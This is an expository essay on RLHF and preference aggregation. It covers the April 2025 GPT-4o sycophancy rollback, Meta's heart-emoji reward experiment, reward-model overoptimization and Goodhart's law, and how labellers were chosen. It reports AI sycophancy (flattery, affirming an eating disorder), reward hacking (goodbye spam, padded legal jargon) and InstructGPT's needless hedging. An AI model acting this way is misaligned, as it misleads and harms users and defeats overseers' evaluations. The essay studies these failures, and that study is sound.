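Even with unlimited data, the choice of which pairs to compare can change the ranking. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half of the annotators value answers A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average utility. If C makes up 2% of the answers compared, with the rest divided equally between A and B, the pooled fit ranks B above A. If C's share rises to 4% and everyone's preferences stay the same, the fit ranks A above B.

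The researchers found similar sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four responses as options and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility, but the next response up the scale won the Borda count. A modest change in how often each option appeared in comparisons changed the Borda winner.

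Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on users' votes. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and shows voters new and highly ranked models more often than others, which could affect the ranking. By contrast, a country's total spending on tea depends on what the shops stock but not on which drinks a statistician asks people to compare.

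### Separate baskets and personalized models

If the students bought booklets instead of using a chatbot, 80 out of 100 would choose essay tips and 20 would choose grant information. Their average utility, leaving aside the price, would be 0.68. A bookshop that used the pooled reward model to forecast sales would stock exactly the right number of each. Average utility is 0.18 lower with the chatbot because it gives everyone the same answer. Of this, 0.10 is lost because the chatbot gives the wrong shared answer, and the other 0.08 would be lost even if it gave the best one.

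Separate baskets also remove the need to compare strengths of preference. All the lower-income students prefer grant information and all the higher-income students prefer essay tips, so a vote within each group is enough to identify its favourite. Strength of preference matters only when both groups must receive the same basket.

A chatbot can come close to this by giving different answers to different users. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one model that accounts for the groups a user belongs to, which may overlap. They prove that each group gets the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer and the KL limit permits it, the group's distortion approaches 1. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated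 comparison per person. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

The benefit depends on what the developer knows about users. Brodkey and colleagues show that if this information is unrelated to preferences, the worst-case guarantee cannot be better than with a single shared answer. Suppose the college chatbot guesses each student's income group and is right with probability $p$, whichever group the student belongs to. If it always acts on the guess, average utility is $0.42+0.26p$. If the guess is right less than 69% of the time, average utility is lower than if the chatbot gave everyone grant information.

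The chatbot could also ask about family income. A student who already knows about the Pell Grant can ask for details, just as shoppers choose their own baskets instead of relying on someone else's guess. But students who have never heard of the grant depend on the chatbot to bring it up.

Evidence that personalization helps is encouraging but limited. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over models without personalization on a set of test tasks. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) fitted separate reward models to groups of annotators and found that they matched each group's preferences better. It did not test what a language model would write after training on these rewards, or weigh the improvement against the computation required.

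Some behaviour has to be the same for everyone. A shopper's purchases mostly affect their own household, but a chatbot that helps one user plan a fraud harms other people. Gârbacea, who favours personalization, acknowledges that it could trap people in filter bubbles or make them easier to manipulate, and proposes keeping it within universal safety limits. Shirali and colleagues also think a single policy may be preferable where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Developers can therefore personalize things like tone, length and the choice between essay tips and grants, but they still have to combine people's views to set the limits.

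They also have to choose what the model does when it has no information about a new user. In the college example, the best default is to give information about grants, the response that pooled comparisons rank last.

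## GPT-4o in April 2025: user ratings used as a training target

The college chatbot fails some of its users because they want something different from the majority. Training on people's approval can also fail when everyone agrees, because people sometimes approve of answers that do them no good. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, after it added user ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the language model that then powered ChatGPT.

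### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, so OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

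The model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. In its 29 April statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI called the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". A fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg.

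OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and offered no experiment separating the effects of the changes.

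The new version did well on OpenAI's standard test sets and in an A/B test, where OpenAI looked at ratings and usage from a small number of users. None of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' ratings and released it. The people who made that decision relied on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

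Average ratings can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an update raises approval from 80% to 82% among 99.9% of users, while approval among the remaining 0.1% drops to zero. Overall approval still rises to 81.9%, but with 500 million users, that 0.1% is 500,000 people. If the model is sycophantic, ratings may not reveal the harm at all, because even the people it harms may press thumbs-up.

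Afterwards OpenAI promised to block releases over issues such as deception or personality even when A/B tests look good, to test for sycophancy before release, and to take its expert testers more seriously. It also planned to let some users try models early and to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Most of these measures add a check that doesn't depend on users' immediate approval.

### Heart emojis at Meta

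An experiment at Meta gives clearer evidence of what such a signal does. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million answers from the Meta AI chatbot to predict which ones users would mark with a heart emoji. They then checked it against ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn hearts. The reward model's average score for a version's answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried that version.

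This is excellent as a forecast. The team then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on this score, keeping the other weights fixed at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

| Weight on the heart score | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

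Users who give a heart often do so at the end of a conversation, and in the training data an answer containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to get a heart. The most heavily trained version kept saying goodbye to a user who typed gibberish. Only about one answer in 1,000 gets a heart, so a 28% rise adds about 280 hearts per million answers, while the number of answers containing "bye" rises by about 21,000.

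The heart score still predicted hearts, which rose along with it, but it was a poor guide to helpfulness, which it had never measured. The helpfulness figures are also estimates, because they come from another reward model. Part of the fall in helpfulness occurred simply because more weight on hearts left less for everything else. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o likewise describes a new signal that favours pleasing answers and an old signal with less influence.

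### How training finds the exceptions

A score can rank a model's usual answers well and still mislead training, because training makes unusual answers more common. The following example adapts one from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A user asks a chatbot whether to quit a job tonight without notice. The starting model gives careful advice 49% of the time, vague advice 49% of the time and enthusiastic praise for the plan 2% of the time. These answers have usefulness 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a reward model based on users' ratings scores them 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. If we draw pairs of different answers from the starting model, the score favours the more useful one 92% of the time. In the other 8% of pairs, it overrates praise, which the starting model rarely gives.

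Because training reweights answers by $e^{r/\lambda}$, a lower $\lambda$ means stronger optimization.

| Training | Careful | Vague | Praise | Average score | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| $\lambda=0.1$ | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| $\lambda=0.03$ | 47% | 0.1% | 53% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

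Light training helps because it mostly replaces vague advice with careful advice, but stronger training then replaces the careful advice with praise. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would think the model was steadily improving.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula for this shift. Suppose a user states a false belief and every answer either agrees with it or corrects it. If $p$ is the starting model's probability of agreeing, training changes it by

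$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1-m_0)$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ among agreeing answers, $m_0$ is the average among correcting ones, and $Z$ is the average among all answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. High scores dominate these averages when optimization is strong, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh many with low ones.

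The researchers then tested public reward models on factual questions where the user leans towards a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers optimized for the score by having a language model write many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on these questions and less common on the others.

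Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as ChatGPT's users do. Someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. However, a developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement, and training could exploit the detector's mistakes as well.

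### Measuring overoptimization

Researchers at OpenAI measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), more than two years before the GPT-4o update. Using human judges to measure the true quality of a huge number of answers would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used this "gold" model to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those choices. They then optimized a language model against a smaller model's score and tracked the gold score.

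They optimized in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-$n$ sampling, where the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the change in the gold score was close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

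Here $\alpha$ reflects the early benefit and $\beta$ the later damage. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, although this may depend on the training settings.

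Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Simple random errors can't explain the fall. If each score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, higher-scoring answers would still be better on average, though by less than their scores suggest.

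*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) emphasizes that an imperfect score doesn't have to make true quality rise and then fall. A score that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly. In 2025 Khalaf and colleagues identified conditions under which true quality rises steadily, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to see how the amount of data limits the gain. In their theoretical model, the gain in true quality is at most about

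$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the fraction of all answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds $\ln(pM)$, further optimization cannot raise this limit and may do harm. Data help very slowly: doubling the limit means raising $pM$ to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold score grew about as slowly as the theory predicts.

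Collecting fresh feedback and refitting the reward model also helps, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the benefit shrinks with each round.

The damage can be large. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model to reason about legal questions. Its reward rose as its answers added citations and legal jargon and grew by an average of 86 words. On 320 questions kept out of training, 141 answers went from right to wrong and four went from wrong to right.

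The experiments with gold models leave out part of what happened to GPT-4o. Because the gold model defines true quality, the experiments measure only the gap between a reward model and the judgments it imitates. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that there is also a gap between the answers people choose and what they actually want. That gap would remain even if a reward model predicted every thumbs-up perfectly.

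### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the percentage of answer pairs it ranks the same way people do. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a reward model with 100% accuracy can be a poor one to train on.

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer it scores higher, but its effect on training also depends on the size of the gap. Suppose a language model gives two answers equally often. If their scores are 1 and 0, training pushes the model firmly towards the better answer. If their scores are 0.51 and 0.50, the ranking is just as accurate but the push is 100 times weaker. Multiplying all the scores by 100 may not be a practical fix, because a reward model can score terrible answers far below good ones while barely distinguishing among the answers that the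 language model actually writes.

Razin and colleagues measure this separation by reward variance, the variance of the scores across the language model's current answers:

$$V=\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]$$

They prove that the time needed to raise true quality by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance averaged over the training prompts. A variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. Since the variance depends on the language model's answers, the best reward model for one language model may be poor for another.

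To test the theory, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and used an established reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. They fitted five new reward models to the established model's choices. These five ranked the language model's answers with 59–66% accuracy, and their scores had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. They made a sixth by squeezing the true scores closer together, which kept its accuracy at 100% but cut its variance to 0.11. The sixth model improved the answers more slowly than less accurate ones did. Early in training, one of the five fitted models worked better than the true scores.

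After one pass through the data, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy also measured on other models' answers, had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models. The advantage of a less accurate reward model is also temporary, because with longer training, true quality stops improving sooner and may fall. In best-of-$n$ sampling, which depends only on how the reward model ranks answers, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

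Accuracy also depends on whose answers the developer tests. The fitted model with the lowest variance ranked other systems' answers with 76% accuracy but the language model's own with only 59%. Razin and colleagues found that training on reward models with this pattern worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. In the example of the user who wants to quit a job, the score's 92% accuracy comes almost entirely from comparing careful advice with vague advice, and strong training eliminates both kinds of advice.

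### Goodhart's law in monetary policy

Economists noticed long before RLHF that measures can fail when people use them as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, the British monetary economist Charles Goodhart discussed money supply targets and warned that a regularity found in past data is likely to break down when "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This became known as Goodhart's law, although Goodhart called it a "throwaway remark", according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*.

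Suppose bank deposits and total spending have risen together for years, and a central bank limits deposits to restrain spending. Banks and their customers have a reason to move money into accounts that the limit doesn't cover. Deposits meet the target, but spending hardly changes. This is close to the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes.

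A regularity can also fail without anyone trying to get around a rule. In an example from Lancaster University, a government restricts the sale of wedding rings to slow population growth, which is unlikely to work because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. Similarly, Meta's goodbyes often came at the end of a satisfying conversation, but adding one doesn't make a conversation satisfying. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways that optimizing a metric can fail.

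Goodhart's wording also covers targets that policymakers miss. Reinhart and Reinhart (2018) count central banks' struggle to raise inflation to its target as a confirmation of the law. With GPT-4o, by contrast, OpenAI got the approval it was aiming for, at least in the trial, but that approval turned out to be a poor guide.

Economic aggregates therefore fail as targets too, but RLHF usually optimizes much harder and faster. The US Federal Reserve normally makes eight scheduled interest-rate decisions a year, choosing each time among a few plausible levels. A training run in Meta's experiment had roughly 10,000 steps of 128 prompts, with four answers compared per prompt, for a total of about five million answers in one or two days. A central bank can watch unemployment and prices between decisions and change course if they move the wrong way. A developer can do something similar only by stopping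 to measure something other than the score.

This is a difference of degree. Websites have long trained recommendation systems on clicks, so some businesses already optimize consumers' behaviour at a similar pace.

The two cases also differ in why the regularity breaks. In the central bank example, banks and savers respond to the target. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model's judgments never changed, but the language model moved towards answers that the smaller model misjudged. RLHF usually works from recorded choices, so annotators cannot respond during training, and their honesty and consistency do not prevent the failure. Users can respond once a model is public. They complained about GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

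A capable enough AI system might also respond to measurement deliberately, as the banks do. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model in this way, and warned that their formulas might not hold for stronger ones. Today's models are far more capable than the ones they tested.

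## InstructGPT's labellers: chosen and instructed by the developer

The ratings that went into GPT-4o came from users judging answers to their own questions. RLHF more often relies on paid annotators who judge answers meant for somebody else, and the developer chooses these annotators and tells them what to look for. A well-documented early case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI made by training its GPT-3 language model to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose and instructed the people whose preferences InstructGPT learned.

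### Four screening tests and a chat room

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates first flagged text that might upset people, such as toxic, sexual or political text, and the researchers compared these flags with their own. Candidates then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that could do this for many groups, but it could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

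The researchers set cut-offs of 75% for agreement on the flags and the rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the writing. These cut-offs were soft because the final choice was a matter of judgment.

The researchers then trained the labellers and gave them detailed written instructions, which were revised as the project went on. Labellers could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and the researchers told them which of these mattered most. Helpfulness came first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness did for the final evaluations, because that was what the researchers really cared about. The researchers had not yet worked out when a model should refuse a request, and left that problem for later.

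InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, and the researchers suspect this is because they told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

The labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Screening for agreement with the researchers therefore didn't produce a group whose members agreed with each other unusually often, although the two groups may not have judged the same material.

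The researchers checked whether a reward model learns only the habits of particular labellers by dividing the labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices and 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers they were trained on. The difference is small, but everyone in the fifth group had passed the same screening as the other four groups. The unscreened labellers, who provide a better test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened labellers did.

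### Anthropic's lighter filter

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic gave their annotators more freedom in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They told the annotators that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

The researchers began with experienced US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 of these workers had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of the workers' conversations with the model and kept those who wrote sophisticated and varied ones, expecting that people who write well would also judge well. They banned a few people for very poor work but did not filter anyone for agreement.

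The researchers later checked about 320 comparisons and found that the workers agreed with them only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many of these workers might have failed OpenAI's 75% cut-off, though the material was different. The largest reward model, trained on the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. We would expect this if part of the disagreement was random error, which largely cancels in fitting the model. Shared errors don't cancel, as in the BART forecast, and the workers often preferred answers containing broken web links.

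The workers could also mark how strongly they preferred an answer, which is some of the information missing from the college chatbot example. Bai and colleagues used these ratings only to drop the weakest preferences, and counted all the others equally.

### Extension, evidence and authority

The philosopher Steve Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely say what annotators' judgments are for, and distinguishes three possible roles. In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. In the evidence role, they help the designers learn a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether it finds a song lyric offensive. In the authority role, they represent the public and are entitled to decide.

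The roles differ when a designer disagrees with the annotators. A designer who uses the annotators as an extension can overrule them. If they are giving evidence, the designer has a reason to reconsider but may still conclude that they are mistaken. If they have authority, the designer has a reason to comply even while thinking them mistaken, much as citizens have a reason to obey a law they would have voted against.

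Each role calls for a different way of collecting and combining the data:

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask, for example | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Against the designers' own answers, or other annotators' | Majority verdict, with disagreement treated as noise |
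| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Against other annotators' answers | Usually a majority verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of what others think | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement, since people's views really differ | Percentages, not a single verdict |
| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Should the system be able to say this? | Not by agreement with each other or with the designers | By a fair rule, with majority rule as a starting point |

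Some roles can be combined. If designers want only to follow community opinion, annotators who report that opinion accurately also extend the designers' judgment. A jury provides both evidence and authority, since people accept its verdict partly because it is likely to be right and partly because its members are randomly selected citizens.

Extension and authority cannot be combined in this way. Representatives have authority only if they are independent of the people they bind. A developer removes that independence when it selects annotators for agreeing with its staff, trains them on worked examples and overrules them when they deviate. Similarly, a government that appointed only its supporters to parliament could not cite parliament's approval as a check on its decisions. Recruiting a representative sample first would not help, because it no longer matters whom the annotators represent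 once they are applying company policy.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT mainly as extension and Anthropic's project as evidence, but finds neither project consistent. OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, which suggests it wanted knowledge its researchers lacked. The instructions for the final evaluations also told labellers to use their own preferences in borderline cases, by asking which answer they would rather receive.

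Coyne's criticism of Anthropic is weaker. He objects that the researchers discussed hard cases with workers in a Slack channel and so mixed their own judgments with the workers'. Bai and colleagues write that they used the channel to make sure the pay was fair and to let workers report problems.

Coyne also suspects that low agreement among annotators is partly due to vague instructions. A labeller who has to decide whether an answer is "harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, personal opinion or community standards. However, all 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered an anonymous survey agreed that the instructions had made their task clear. Coyne could still be right, because people can be confident about a task and yet understand it differently.

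### When a biased sample is intended

Economists usually treat a non-random sample as a flaw. If they use the wages of people with jobs to estimate what everyone could earn, the estimate will be too high whenever people with poor earning prospects stay out of work. This is called selection bias, and James Heckman developed methods of correcting it, for which he shared the 2000 Nobel prize with McFadden.

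OpenAI's screening creates the same bias on purpose. Suppose 40% of candidates share the researchers' view that a certain kind of joke is acceptable. Those who share it pass the screening half the time, and the others pass 10% of the time. The share of people with this view among those hired is then about 77%. In general,

$$\bar v_{\text{hired}}=\bar v+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q,v)}{\bar q}$$

where $v$ is 1 for candidates who hold the view and 0 for the rest, $q$ is a candidate's chance of passing, and the bars denote averages. Here the last term adds 37 percentage points. An economist who wanted to know what the candidates think would remove it by counting each hired person who rejects the jokes five times. A developer who wants labellers to judge as its researchers do would regard the 37 points as a sign that the screening worked.

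The same ambiguity affects disagreement. Suppose all labellers apply the same standard and each is right 84% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two labellers will then agree about 73% of the time, as OpenAI's did, and a majority of three will be right 93% of the time. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 84% of people firmly prefer one kind of answer and 16% firmly prefer another. Two people chosen at random will again agree 73% of the time, and a majority of three will side with the larger group 93% of the time. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show whether a majority vote is correcting errors or outvoting a minority.

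If labellers are an extension of the developer, the first interpretation is mostly right. The complaint by Gölz and colleagues that the pooled reward describes a "mythical" user then doesn't apply, because the reward is meant to estimate the developer's standard, not to describe the labellers. Combining many imperfect judgments is a sensible way to estimate that standard. In this role a labeller is less like a shopper than a clerk in a statistics office who sorts job descriptions into official categories. The office doesn't choose its clerks to represent the workforce, and if two of them disagree, a supervisor can consult the manual.

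Even then, not all disagreement is error, because the developer's standard is not entirely uniform. Ouyang and colleagues note that researchers in an earlier project on summaries agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, no more often than InstructGPT's labellers did.

If a developer instead says that its annotators speak for the public, everything that can go wrong when economists combine different people's preferences can go wrong here too, and the sample adds another problem. InstructGPT's labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and three-quarters of those who answered a survey were under 35. Forty people would be too few even if OpenAI had drawn them at random. On a question that splits the public evenly, the result would typically be off by about eight percentage points, and a group that makes up 2% of the public would have a 45%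 chance of being left out entirely. Hiring 40,000 people would solve both problems, but it would not remove the bias from choosing people who agree with the researchers.

Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to the preferences of their labellers, of the customers who supplied most of the prompts, and of themselves, since they wrote the labellers' instructions. They do not claim to speak for the public or argue that any of these groups are the right people to ask.

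### Published specifications and AI graders

In 2022 much of OpenAI's standard for model behaviour was in labelling instructions and chat-room replies to labellers. Since 2024 the company has published a Model Spec, a long description of how it wants its models to behave. It contains hard rules that nobody outside OpenAI can override and defaults that developers and users can change. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the result.

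On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds this hierarchy essentially unchanged, with the Spec still the only source of instructions at the highest level. OpenAI's current models do not yet fully follow the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

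Once a standard is written down, a language model can apply it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A grading model receives a prompt, some written principles and two answers labelled A and B. The developer records the probability that the grader picks A, perhaps 0.8, and trains the reward model on that number instead of on a person's choice. This is much cheaper than paying annotators, and Coyne cites early studies in which it did as well or better on benchmarks.

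With a single grader, this step no longer involves combining many people's choices. The problem partly remains, though, because the grader learned how to interpret words like "harmful" from text written by many people. When OpenAI built a grader to apply its Spec, it acknowledged that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules.

### What is left for people to decide

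OpenAI compared that grader with human opinion in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of contentious prompts, and the grader ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A written rule has to take sides on these subjects, so a high average is little evidence of agreement on them. OpenAI also chose the prompts and recruited only people who could read English, a restriction it lists as a source of selection bias.

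People can also write the criteria that a grader applies. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the same participants, who had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts. Some conflict directly, such as two for a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, where one is to leave out religious commentary and the other is to include the Islamic context.

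The researchers therefore had to aggregate again, this time over reasons instead of answers. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average rating from one person. When a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it, so this rule favours the criteria that the researchers supplied. A shorter version keeps up to four popular criteria that don't conflict, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

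In a follow-up with new answers, both versions predicted an individual's preference between two answers a little over 60% of the time and matched the order of the crowd's combined ranking for about 75% of pairs. The criteria describe a crowd better than a person, but anyone can read them and object to a particular one, which isn't possible with a reward model's parameters.

OpenAI has moved in the other direction on style, deleting most of its detailed guidance in October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it did so because it regards each user's own feedback and context as the evidence of what that user likes. This makes users close to consumers choosing their own goods. OpenAI kept a firmer rule for objectivity. Users can ask for a particular slant, but the model should not adopt one because it predicts they want to hear it.

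Annotators are also still useful when they know something that a rule's author and the grader don't. A pharmacist can spot a wrong dose, and a native speaker can recognise an insult that a literal translation hides. Such annotators provide evidence, so a developer should choose them for their knowledge.

### Moving the choice to the author

A written standard makes disagreement among annotators easier to interpret, but critics can object that it only moves the value choices from the pool of annotators to whoever writes the instructions. Suppose InstructGPT's 40 labellers compare two answers to a question about a tax return, one very helpful but containing a false statement, the other accurate but of little use. If they follow the training instructions perfectly, they all choose the helpful answer. If they follow the evaluation instructions perfectly, they all choose the accurate one. Agreement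 is 100% both times, and neither result shows what the labellers would have preferred without instructions. High agreement can therefore show that a developer has communicated its own preference clearly without showing that many people share it.

In its March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI replies that somebody has to make such choices, because no amount of intelligence determines how to trade one value against another. It argues that a published rule at least lets outsiders see the choice and dispute it. That is an advantage over a pool of comparisons, in which the weight given to different people's values is hard to see. But outsiders who dispute a rule cannot change it. In Coyne's terms, the 1,000 people OpenAI surveyed gave evidence, while the company kept the authority to decide. Its internal review adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI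 added that it was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in its hierarchy.

Coyne does not think this is always wrong. A company may reasonably choose its chatbot's tone, and when it keeps control, it is clear who is responsible for any harm. But he thinks developers should seek binding decisions from representatives of the public on politically contested questions. He thinks the worst arrangement is for a company to advertise its annotators' independence while still deciding everything itself, because it then appears to share responsibility that is still its own.

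One way to give the public real authority is to let it write the principles and have an AI model apply them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) develops a process for collecting public input and using it to train a language model. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing from citizens' assemblies or letting people elect representatives. The members of such a body will disagree, so their preferences have to be combined too. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, who could be ranking three draft principles:

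| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C wins under Borda count. A wins by 12 to 11 under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes. B wins under ranked pairs, which uses head-to-head majorities. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so ranked pairs breaks the cycle by discarding the narrowest majority, A's over B. Somebody has to choose the voting rule before the representatives can choose a principle, and if the developer chooses it, the developer still has some influence over the outcome.

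## Purchases and ratings: do annotators' answers express preferences?

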